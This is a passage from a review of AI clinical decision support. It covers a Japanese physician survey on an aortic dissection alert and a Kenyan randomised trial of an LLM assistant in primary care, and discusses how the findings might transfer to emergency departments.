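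Physicians in Japan were more positive about a tool with a single purpose. In *Acceptance, Barriers, and Facilitators to Implementing Artificial Intelligence–Based Decision Support Systems*, Fujimori, Liu and colleagues (2022) showed 14 of them an alert for aortic dissection, the condition that killed the patient in the Ottawa study. On a scale from 1 to 5, the physicians' average agreement was 4.1 that the alert would be useful in their job, but only 3.1 that it would help them work faster. All 14 thought it would fit easily into their routine. Six considered it unnecessary for typical cases, and six said it could help with difficult ones.

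These physicians tried the alert on written cases over a video call, so false alarms did not interrupt patient care. The software gives a warning when the estimated probability of a dissection passes 9% or rises sharply. For patients at the 9% threshold, about ten warnings in 11 would be false even if the estimates were perfectly accurate. That many false warnings may be acceptable for such a deadly disease, but on a real shift each one would add to the interruptions physicians already face. Several members of the research team also worked for TXP Medical, whose ethics committee reviewed the study.

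### An LLM in Kenyan clinics

Tests of LLMs with live emergency patients are at an early stage. *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients* (2026), a feasibility study, found that the model took structured histories well and agreed moderately well with physicians about diagnosis. The model also tended to recommend admission and more tests, as GPT-4-turbo had done with past cases in San Francisco.

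*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger randomised trial in 16 primary care clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use an LLM tool called AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

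AI Consult sends what the clinician types into the record to GPT-4o, with the patient's identity removed. The clinician does not have to ask a question. The software shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor issue and red for a critical one, along with its advice. The clinician can accept, change or ignore this advice.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level or emergency care, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool judged each case. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08) favoured the AI group.

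The direction changed because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than others, the raw percentages partly reflect where patients went. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

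The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, but not the more modest benefit that earlier work at the same clinics would suggest. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a Penda Health and OpenAI study of nearly 40,000 visits, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with a nearly identical tool. Even if treatment failures fell by the full 16%, they would drop only from 20 to about 17 per 1,000 patients. The trial was too small to distinguish that from no effect, so its result does not contradict the earlier one.

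The trial did find better notes with AI: expert reviewers read the records of 2,000 visits, and the odds that a record contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high (interval 1.28 to 2.36). Treatment plans improved by a similar amount. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as better clinical decision-making, which may be right, but clinicians could copy the LLM's suggestions into the record, and a better note helps the patient only if the care changes too. The trial found no clear difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly.

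The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. They rated it unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 716 cases. Since most of the advice was good, the most common problem was probably that clinicians did not follow it fully. This is the opposite of automation bias, though clinicians could still accept some of the bad advice.

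### From the clinic to the emergency department

AI Consult's design could suit an ED. Clinicians don't have to query it separately, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without it. The LLM cost about four cents per patient. A similar design would avoid the typing that Swiss residents had to do to use Isabel, and its colours would let a busy physician see at a glance whether the advice needed attention.

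The trial's results are harder to transfer to emergency departments. It excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral, and only 1.5% of its patients were over 55, whereas the median age in DDX-BRO was 53. Six patients died during the study, far too few to show whether the tool prevents deaths from missed diagnoses. Emergency patients are more likely to have dangerous diseases, so the benefits of good advice and the harms of bad advice could both be greater for them.

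Clinical officers also often work without a senior colleague to consult. An LLM may help more on a night shift with one doctor than in a department where a consultant reviews every case, as in the Swiss trial. The Kenyan clinics had regular audits and feedback, which may have left less room for improvement there too.

Timing could be the biggest practical difference. A clinical officer sees one patient in a consulting room and fills in the record during the visit, so AI Consult can respond before the patient leaves. Emergency physicians often write their notes much later, and those Henreid and colleagues observed were still working on records after their shifts ended. If the dizzy woman's physician wrote the note then, software that relied on it could flag the missing eye examination only after the patient had gone home. An ED version would have to use information available earlier, such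 as the triage note, test orders and results, or a recording of the conversation.
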